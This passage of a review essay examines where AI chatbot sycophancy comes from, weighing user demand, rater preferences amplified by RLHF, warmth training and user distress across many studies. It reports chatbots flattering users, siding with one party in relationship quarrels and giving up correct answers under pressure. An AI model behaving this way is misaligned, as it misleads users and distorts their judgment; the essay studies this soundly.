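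The effect on people's judgment was half as large in the live chats as in the first experiment, probably because people already have settled opinions about their own quarrels. The effect on their intention to return, which this view depends on, shrank much less, though it is based on what people said they would do.

People did not seem to notice that they were being flattered. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more. A warm, human-like tone did not change how right they felt. People preferred advice they believed a person had written, but flattery swayed them just as much when they knew it came from a machine. Someone who sincerely wants an honest opinion, and is not seeking validation in any ordinary sense, can therefore still reward agreement.

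Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and people more certain of being right. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation. The article quotes the researchers' warning about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". The work was not yet peer-reviewed when PsyPost covered it.

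Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from standard models, only from models instructed to be sycophantic or the reverse. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment on everyday and economic decisions, an ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but moved people's choices away from that leaning. The gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

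So agreeable chatbots can improve people's decisions, at least when they also supply facts the user had overlooked. This is consistent with the second view, which claims only that people like agreement. But people may return to an agreeable chatbot partly because it is informative.

### Approval, or the absence of disapproval

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved. They had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore cannot show whether participants were attracted by praise or put off by criticism.

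Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. The version with no special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one test, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it ended up correct on 60% of questions, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

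Two hundred people then each discussed three debatable topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four chatbots. They rated the accurate chatbot lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, even though the stronger of them would abandon almost any correct answer under pressure.

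With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone along with its opinions, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, the result matches Conlon and Schwardmann's, whose participants slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. Approval seems to rise steeply from a candid chatbot to an ordinary one, then level off.

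If that is right, training on approval should make chatbots fairly sycophantic, but not increasingly so. That would explain why sycophancy has hardly risen since 2024 in the models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared. HH, the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, doesn't quite fit, because trial users preferred it to a model that many people already found sycophantic. But they may have liked its other improvements.

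### Three weeks of advice

People who enjoy one conversation with a flattering chatbot might tire of it by the tenth. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (May 2026). They also built a neutral chatbot, which the Science paper lacked. GPT-4o wrote an answer without instructions to take any side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. All versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone.

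In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want different kinds of support from someone close to them or from a chatbot. They wanted understanding and reassurance far more from people than from chatbots, and practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering one felt more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validated (by 0.73), but did not find its information any better. People who hadn't come to a chatbot for validation still received it and rated it highly.

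In the third study, 592 people reported what they expected from a conversation about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After flattery, they expected to need more effort to be understood, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Both effects were modest, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

The fourth study lasted three weeks. Researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about something unwise the user was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

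People did not tire of the flattery over the three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were a little less satisfied with their real social life, at 5.51 against 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people as before. Flattery did not change how humble they were about their own opinions.

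These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trial also can't show whether people would have kept coming back on their own, because the researchers paid them and gave a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out, with no clear difference between versions. The trial is still evidence against the idea that people come to hate flattery after a few weeks, at least when it is fairly mild and about personal subjects.

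In the fifth study, the blind choice among the three chatbots, 54.6% of 500 people (273) picked the flattering one, and they were especially likely to say that it understood them best. The researchers found no difference between people who picked different chatbots in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. The reported test statistic implies that the other two chatbots received about 125 and 102 votes, but not which received which. A company that offered only the most popular of the three would offer the flattering one.

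### Are some people more susceptible?

Before collecting their data, Ibrahim and colleagues planned to test whether flattery had larger effects on lonely or needy people, as it should if it mainly appeals to them. In the three-week trial, the effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice beforehand. In the second study, frequent users of AI rated the flattering chatbot much as others did. In the third, people's closeness to their chosen confidant made no difference.

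Cheng and colleagues tested many traits too and concluded that "almost anyone can be susceptible". None of the traits changed the effect of flattery on trust or intention to return. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, however, flattery made people with a favourable attitude to AI feel even more in the right. In one table in the October 2025 preprint of their paper, intention to return was also 0.43 points higher for each extra point of favourable attitude, nearly as large as the effect of flattery (0.51). People who like AI may therefore become regular users without any flattery.

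In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly were also no easier to sway. After talking to the chatbot, they moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did.

The main reason to take these results seriously is that they agree. Each is weaker evidence alone than it sounds, because comparing the effects in two groups takes far more people than finding an average effect. The three-week trial had roughly 340 people in each arm and found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations on where people would go for advice. By a rough calculation, if the half of participants with weaker social networks had felt twice the effect that the other half did, the trial would have detected the difference only about 13% of the time. If the effect had come entirely from that half, the chance would have been about 70%. So the trial is decent evidence that flattery also works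 on people with stronger social networks, but very poor evidence that it works equally on everyone.

None of these studies measured the wish for validation. Agreeable people like to get along with others, which isn't the same as wanting to be told they are right. The validation-seeking users described in the first view could have been in these samples, and responded more strongly, without any of the tested traits identifying them.

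### People who dislike flattery

In the choice study, 45% of people preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot after only a few turns, so "almost everyone" is too strong if it means that nearly everyone would choose flattery over the alternatives. It may be more accurate to say that most people lean toward flattery on personal matters and few dislike it enough to leave.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) helps to explain when flattery puts people off. Its 224 participants each used one of four chatbots, which were either complimentary or neutral and either kept their position or moved it towards the user's. Complimentary chatbots that shifted position seemed less authentic and were trusted less, while neutral chatbots that shifted seemed more authentic and were trusted more. People seem to dislike flattery that they can recognise, and to trust a chatbot more when it moves towards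 their opinion without complimenting them.

This fits the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025, which were mostly about gushing praise. It also suggests that annoyed users may not correct the problem, because their thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to stop praising every question while it goes on agreeing with them. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since a warm tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but warmth isn't quite the same as compliments.

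*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* shows how people respond when flattery irritates them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 terms related to flattery and gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. Many people found the praise annoying and inefficient. One had learned to skip the compliments, another had switched to Grok, a rival chatbot, and others had stopped discussing personal matters with ChatGPT. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic.

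The researchers counted 9.46% of the discussion as negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.96% as positive. These figures come from word lists, so a cheerful word could count as positive even if it referred to something other than the flattery, and people who post about ChatGPT's manner are not typical users. A nearly even split on such a forum is still surprising, because irritated people usually have more reason to post.

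Unlike the people who complained about the flattery, those who defended it were often dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, thought poorly of themselves, or had few people to support them. Some said it had saved their lives. Perhaps many people like quiet agreement, while open praise appeals mainly to those who get little of it elsewhere. The first view would then be right about praise and the second about agreement. Nobody has tested this directly, and the forum posts can't show how many users who didn't post feel the same way.

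### What the samples leave out

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Such a sample contains plenty of people with few friends, so we can learn something about ordinary isolation from the result on social networks, but almost nothing about rare and severe states.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a state is that rare, a sample of 1,364 people split into four groups would include about two people in that state, with a 13% chance of including none. Someone in a psychotic episode is also unlikely to finish 12 scheduled sessions and their surveys. Even if flattery affected such people ten times as strongly as anyone else, the averages and the tests of individual traits would look almost the same. A two-group trial would need about 64 such people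 in each group to detect a medium-sized effect on them (half a standard deviation), which means recruiting some 85,000 people.

The results therefore don't rule out that vulnerable users are more susceptible than others, and Ibrahim and colleagues call for more research on who is affected and how. But a group this small could hardly steer a chatbot's training through its ratings alone. If 0.15% of users each gave five times as much feedback as everyone else, they would supply about 0.7% of the total. To supply half, each would have to give more than 600 times as much as anyone else.

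## Third view: sycophancy comes from raters and training, not from user demand

According to the third view, a chatbot learns to agree with people before the public uses it. It learns this from the text it is first trained on, from the people a company pays to compare answers, and from the company's efforts to make it friendly. Validation-seeking and vulnerable users would therefore encounter flattery even if developers never looked at their ratings.

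The dates fit this account. Ethan Perez and colleagues published tests for sycophancy in language models in 2022, and ChatGPT opened to the public only at the end of that November, so very few ordinary people had rated a chatbot's answers by then. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites this and later work for two patterns, neither of which requires public demand for flattery: larger models tend to be more sycophantic, and models often become more so when companies train them on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

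Open-weight models, such as the seven in the Science study of flattery, offer weaker support for this view. A company can't see the chats of people who run its model themselves, but the makers of those seven also run their own chat services, so their models may still have learned something from users.

### The writing a model starts from

People often agree without being convinced, and they soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep the peace. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, therefore expected that warm language and a reluctance to contradict would occur together in the human writing that models learn from. A model that learns the warmth would then tend to learn the reluctance too.

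Sycophancy grows with model size, which is consistent with this, since larger models usually reproduce the patterns in their training text more closely. But the evidence is indirect, because the trend doesn't show which patterns are responsible.

For newer models, it is also hard to say how much sycophancy was there before users had any influence. Ibrahim and her co-authors built their training set from a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Text like this now circulates on the internet, so a base model trained on it learns partly from earlier chatbots and the people who chose to share their chats.

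### What raters choose

After pretraining, a company shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It then trains a preference model to predict their choices and uses the model's scores as a reward signal. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined such choices in 2023. According to Shapira and colleagues, they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

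*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into the question "which is better?", so collecting more comparisons can't remove it. Raters have to reduce many considerations to one choice, and agreement with the user is easy to see and tends to go with an impression of quality.

How much harm a rater's preference does depends on how the preference model turns choices into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that if one answer scores d points more than another, raters pick it with probability

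P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, the preference model learns an advantage of about 0.5 for agreement. That is a mild taste, and no individual rater need be aware of it.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still find the agreeing answer kinder. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The researchers conjecture that it is, but they haven't tested this.

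ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own prompts, whereas a company can give raters prompts that someone else wrote. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, training would produce more sycophancy if users replaced raters, even if the users were no needier than the raters.

### How training multiplies a small preference

Training on a reward doesn't just copy the raters' preference into the model. It can enlarge it, and the size of the enlargement follows from a short calculation. In the standard idealised form, training looks for the mix of answers that maximises

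E[r(y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ gives the probabilities of the starting model's answers, and π gives those of the trained model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The best solution reweights every answer by exp(β × reward):

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(βr(y)) / Z

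Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now let A be 1 when an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it corrects the user. Before training, the rate of agreement is E₀[A], the average of A over the starting model's answers. After training it is E₀[A·exp(βr)] / Z. The difference is

(E₀[A·exp(βr)] − E₀[A]·E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(A, exp(βr)) / Z

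Because Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreement and exp(βr) have a positive covariance, meaning they tend to be high together. When training is gentle enough that βr is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition becomes a positive covariance between agreement and the reward itself. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, and β is 2. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, from about 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 1.17, so the model now agrees 54% of the time. With β at 4, it would agree 76% of the time, though raters would still prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

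The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with users beforehand. A model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7% with β at 2. If a model almost always gives the right answer regardless of what the user believes, training has little flattery to amplify. This may be one reason flattery persists most on questions without a clear answer.

When training is strong, average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is tactful and well explained, scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.3, well below agreement. With training strength β at 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With β at 2, it falls to 7%, because the exponential gives the few excellent corrections much more weight. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this form to show that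 stronger training can reverse the direction of the change.

Raters' choices can also make the effect of training hard to see. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are outrageous and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. With β at 1, training would nonetheless raise agreement from 30% to 37%, because milder agreement would become more common while the outrageous answers almost disappeared.

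Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the 54% example, subtracting 0.5 brings the rate back to the model's original 30%, but no lower. The correction also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

### How often rewards favour agreement

The same researchers measured how often preference models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions where the user had either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public preference models, trained on people's comparisons, then scored all the answers.

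On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three preference models, even though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

They then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger selection. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A publicly available model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

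These results support the mechanism but weaken the claim that asking people which answer is better makes sycophancy unavoidable. On most of these prompts, preference models trained on people's comparisons scored truthful answers higher, and stronger selection made answers more accurate. The experiment is also confounded, as its designers acknowledge, because the instructions that produced agreement probably also produced a more encouraging style, and the preference models may have been scoring the style. Companies' own preference models are often much larger, and their scores on such prompts are not public.

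### Training for warmth

Developers also choose a tone for their chatbots, and that choice can make a model more sycophantic even when no rater or user compares answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 of the donated ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with verifiable answers.

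The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates between 4% and 35%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed except in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

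When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Well over half of that gap remained when the user stated no belief, so warmth seems to reduce accuracy in general and also make the models more likely to agree with users. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Instructing a model to be warm had effects similar to those of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

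The finding about sadness is probably the most important for the third view. A warm model can give distressed users worse answers even if it has learned nothing from distressed users, because it responds to what they write. The training conversations covered many subjects, and a company that trained a companion app on intimate chats might get a larger effect. But messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a wrong guess may be rare in practice.

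The experiment can't show where the link between warmth and agreement came from. All five models had already been through their makers' post-training, so the link might have come from the original training text or from earlier raters, and Ibrahim and colleagues name both possibilities. User demand also has some influence on warmth, since companies make chatbots friendly partly because they expect people to like it. But that influence comes through the company's guess about its users, so it doesn't require any particular group of users to be present.

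### How a question is phrased

A trained model can be candid with one person and flatter another who asks about the same thing. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and rewrote each as ten statements. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Some statements expressed a belief or a conviction, some used "I" and others "the user", and some denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts, and two language models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

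Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed, from plain claims to beliefs to convictions, and was higher when the statement was worded with "I" than with "the user".

Sycophancy fell more when a model turned the user's statement into a question before answering it than when the researchers told the model not to be sycophantic. It fell most when a separate model did the rewording, so that the answering model saw only the question. Changing "I" to "the user" helped only a little.

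Users who seek validation can therefore get more flattery without affecting training. Someone who wants a belief confirmed is likely to state it firmly and in the first person, which is the phrasing that produced the most sycophancy in the experiment. However, a language model wrote the experiment's statements, so they didn't come from people who held those beliefs. The topics had no clear right answer, so the two graders had to judge when agreement was excessive, and one consistently gave higher scores than the other. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models, which fits its history of sycophancy.

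### What models assume about the user

Phrasing might matter because it changes what a model infers about the person. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the likely state of mind behind a message. ("Assumption" here means what a model writes when asked and patterns in its internal activity, without implying that it holds beliefs.) For requests for advice and Reddit posts about quarrels, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of descriptions. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini's. For ordinary chat logs, the most common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

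The researchers then tested whether such assumptions affect the answers. They had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including whether the user wanted validation and whether the user was right. For each dimension they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from a model's internal activity. A probe gives a direction v in that activity, and the researchers could push a model along it while it was writing:

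h′ = h + α·v

where h is the model's internal state and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support or validation made answers more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Measured by a preference model, the quality of the answers hardly changed. Pushing directly on sycophancy worked too, but it damaged quality more.

When the researchers steered models towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity, the models unexpectedly became vaguer, perhaps because they treated objectivity as having no opinion. Steering also had little effect on factual errors. The researchers caution that their steering directions may partly capture features of language that only correlate with the assumptions.

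*Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of this work on 300 requests for advice. The original model mentioned "seeking validation" for 27% of them, while variants built around different pictures of AI users did so for 10% to 17%. So the assumption that users want validation is fairly easy to change. But in the variant built around antisocial users, assuming that someone wanted emotional support no longer predicted a validating answer, so the link may not hold for every model.

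Cheng, Sieh and colleagues explain the assumption by saying that models learn from conversations between people, where a question like "did I mess up?" is often a request for comfort. They asked one group what kind of support they would mainly expect from an AI system when asking it a question, and another group what kind the asker was seeking from other people. For messages worded to seek validation indirectly, 94% chose reassurance or empathy when the question was for other people, and 58% did when it was for an AI system. For Reddit quarrels, the figures were 68% and 54%.

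So models may treat people as a friend would when those people want something closer to an adviser. But even in the AI case more than half expected comfort, so the assumption looks exaggerated rather than wrong. The two groups also answered differently worded questions, one about themselves and the other about someone else, which could account for some of the gap. And people don't always choose what they say they expect. In the blind test of three chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a majority preferred the flattering one.

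### Pressure within a conversation

Everything so far comes from laboratory prompts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined real conversations, and its results are the best available evidence on how users' behaviour within a chat relates to flattery. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

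A second classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. By this standard, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In relationship chats, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Relationships produced more sycophantic conversations than any other subject. Going by the published percentages, they made up an eighth of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

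Pushback might explain Claude's rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without.

Pushback explains little of the higher sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. If pushback raises the rate by nine percentage points and is six points more common in these conversations, it should raise their rate by only about half a point. Their rate is 16 points above the overall rate, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as one-sided accounts, the subject itself or the way people write about it. The classifier also counted giving in to pushback as sycophancy, so conversations without pushback had fewer ways to be counted as sycophantic.

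Anthropic's figures are also slightly inconsistent. If at least 15% of conversations include pushback, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it would average more than 10%, not the reported 9%. Anthropic may have calculated the rates on slightly different sets of conversations.

Controlled tests give better evidence that pressure itself makes a difference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions they could reliably answer, and counted how many answers changed after a user stated a wrong opinion. All three models gave way more often when the user pressed the opinion over several rounds than when they stated it once.

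Anthropic used its findings to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to draw flattery from Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude, rather than human raters or users, graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

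To test the result, the researchers took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new models the first part of each conversation as though those models had written the earlier replies themselves, which makes it harder to change course. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. It also improved in other areas of guidance, though the training scenarios were only about relationships.

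The halving wasn't measured in ordinary use, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate fell to 12.5%. The test also used conversations in which earlier models had failed, which favours a new model. If Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, some of its failures were due to chance and would not have recurred on a second attempt. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training scenarios caused the drop, because much else changed between the two versions and it trained no version without those scenarios. Another Claude model did the grading, though staff checked a small sample by hand.

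Even a clean result would show only that training can reduce sycophancy, not that training caused it. It would still contradict the idea that a company must wait for its users to change, because Claude's users were presumably much the same people before and after the update.

### Three things called demand

"Demand" can mean three things in this dispute. The first is the preferences of raters, the people paid to compare answers, which can affect a model before anyone outside the company uses it. The second is users' ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI added as a reward signal in April 2025, which can affect the next version. The third is pressure from users within a conversation, such as pushing back or stating a conviction, which affects the model's answers immediately but doesn't change the model itself.

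The third view is strongest as the claim that sycophancy can arise without users' ratings. Users affect the flattery they receive, as the experiments on phrasing and repeated pressure show. Those experiments aren't enough to support the first view, because a chatbot that gives way to insistent users doesn't become more flattering to everyone else unless the insistent users' conversations or ratings enter training.

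A developer could isolate the raters' contribution by saving copies of one model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on raters' choices and after adding signals from users. It could then give every copy the same prompts. Flattery already present before the last stage can't have come from the user signals added in that stage, although users of earlier chatbots may have influenced the training text or the raters.

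To compare raters with users directly, researchers would only need both groups to judge the same pairs of answers. Suppose users picked the agreeing answer 73% of the time and raters picked it 62% of the time. The advantage for agreement would then double from 0.5 to 1, and training with β at 2 would raise agreement from 30% to 76% rather than 54%. If some raters judged answers to their own prompts and others judged answers to those same prompts, comparing the two groups would show how much of the gap between users and raters comes from people defending their own beliefs.

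User pressure can make a chatbot look more sycophantic when the model hasn't changed, so detecting its effect requires a different comparison. In Anthropic's sample, the rate outside relationship conversations was about 6.8%. If relationship questions doubled from 12% to 24% of guidance conversations and each rate stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%. A developer might blame that increase on its latest training, and a critic might blame a feedback loop, though only the mix of questions had changed. To distinguish these causes, developers could run each new version on a fixed set of conversations as well as measuring live ones. If the live rate rose and the fixed one did not, users would be bringing different questions or pressing harder. If both rose, the model would have changed, and testing the saved copies could identify the stage at which it did.

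## Fourth view: distress and lack of help bring people to chatbots, and flattery is incidental

On the fourth view, a chatbot's users may start bringing it more personal questions because they are lonely, anxious or depressed, and human help costs money or takes months to arrange. A chatbot is cheap, patient and available at any hour, so they would use it whether or not it flattered them.

### The reasons people give

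For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Over six months, eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a closing interview.

Several had stopped therapy or never started it because of the price. One could not afford $200, or even the reduced rate that BetterHelp, an online therapy service, offered. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Others had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs, or faced waits of several months. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health care in the United States, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were not taking new patients.

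Some participants had friends or a therapist but held back from them. One said that friends "get fatigued" by constant complaints. Another felt judged by real people, even when they weren't judging, but felt no shame with the chatbot. A remote worker with few outside contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend". One participant wished for a person to talk to instead of a chatbot.

Most of the 18 began using a chatbot for work, schoolwork or planning, not for support, and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. This counts against the idea that flattery attracts such users. It also qualifies the fourth view slightly, because distress changed how these people used a chatbot they already had, and only in some cases led them to find one.

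Interviews like these can show which motives exist but not how common they are. Vecchione and colleagues recruited only current users, so their sample leaves out people who tried a chatbot for comfort and gave up. People also tend to give respectable reasons for what they do. Someone who came back to hear that they were right might sincerely say that therapy was too expensive.

### Who asks for help

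Surveys give a better idea of scale. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. Of these, 13.1% had sought advice from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The figure was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, based on only 147 people. Almost 93% of all those who had sought advice found it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers thought low cost, immediacy and a sense of privacy probably explained the high use, but they hadn't asked why people used it.

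When many of the same researchers repeated the survey with 1,009 people in November 2025, using slightly different wording, the share had risen to 19.2%. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) also found that 63.3% of these users had told nobody, which fits the motives of stigma and privacy. The growth seems to have come from occasional users. The proportion of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, but they made up a similar share of all young people in both surveys, about 8.6% in the first and 8.2% in the second.

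The second survey gives less support to the idea that people use chatbots because they lack help. Of those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice. The published figures imply a rate of about 17% among everyone else. After adjusting for age, sex, race and region, people who had spoken to a doctor had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot. If a shortage of care were the main cause, they would probably have had lower odds than everyone else.

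Distress may lead people both to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot. But about 70% of the young people who had asked a chatbot had not spoken to a doctor, so many of them could have been using it in place of care. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed used chatbots to fill gaps in other support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable.

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found similar levels of use among teenagers. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Of these, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 57% for finding information and 54% for schoolwork. These figures do not show why teenagers use chatbots in these ways.

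According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026, compared with 2% of those aged 65 or over. Younger adults use chatbots more for nearly everything, but they were ten times as likely as the oldest group to use one for support and only about 2.7 times as likely to use one to search for information. Unless older people need far less comfort, need alone can't explain this gap, and willingness to confide in a machine must also matter.

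### Whether the listening helps

If chatbots met the need that brought people to them, flattery would not be needed to explain why people return. Trials mostly find brief relief. In an early experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person or YouTube, or did nothing, and rated their loneliness. The chatbot reduced loneliness, but the session was short.

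Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues ran a longer trial, first described in Li's thesis at the University of British Columbia (UBC), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as an ideal friend might.

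Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users were in a less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers, but ended the trial no less lonely than them. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggested that people also need the chance to care for someone else.

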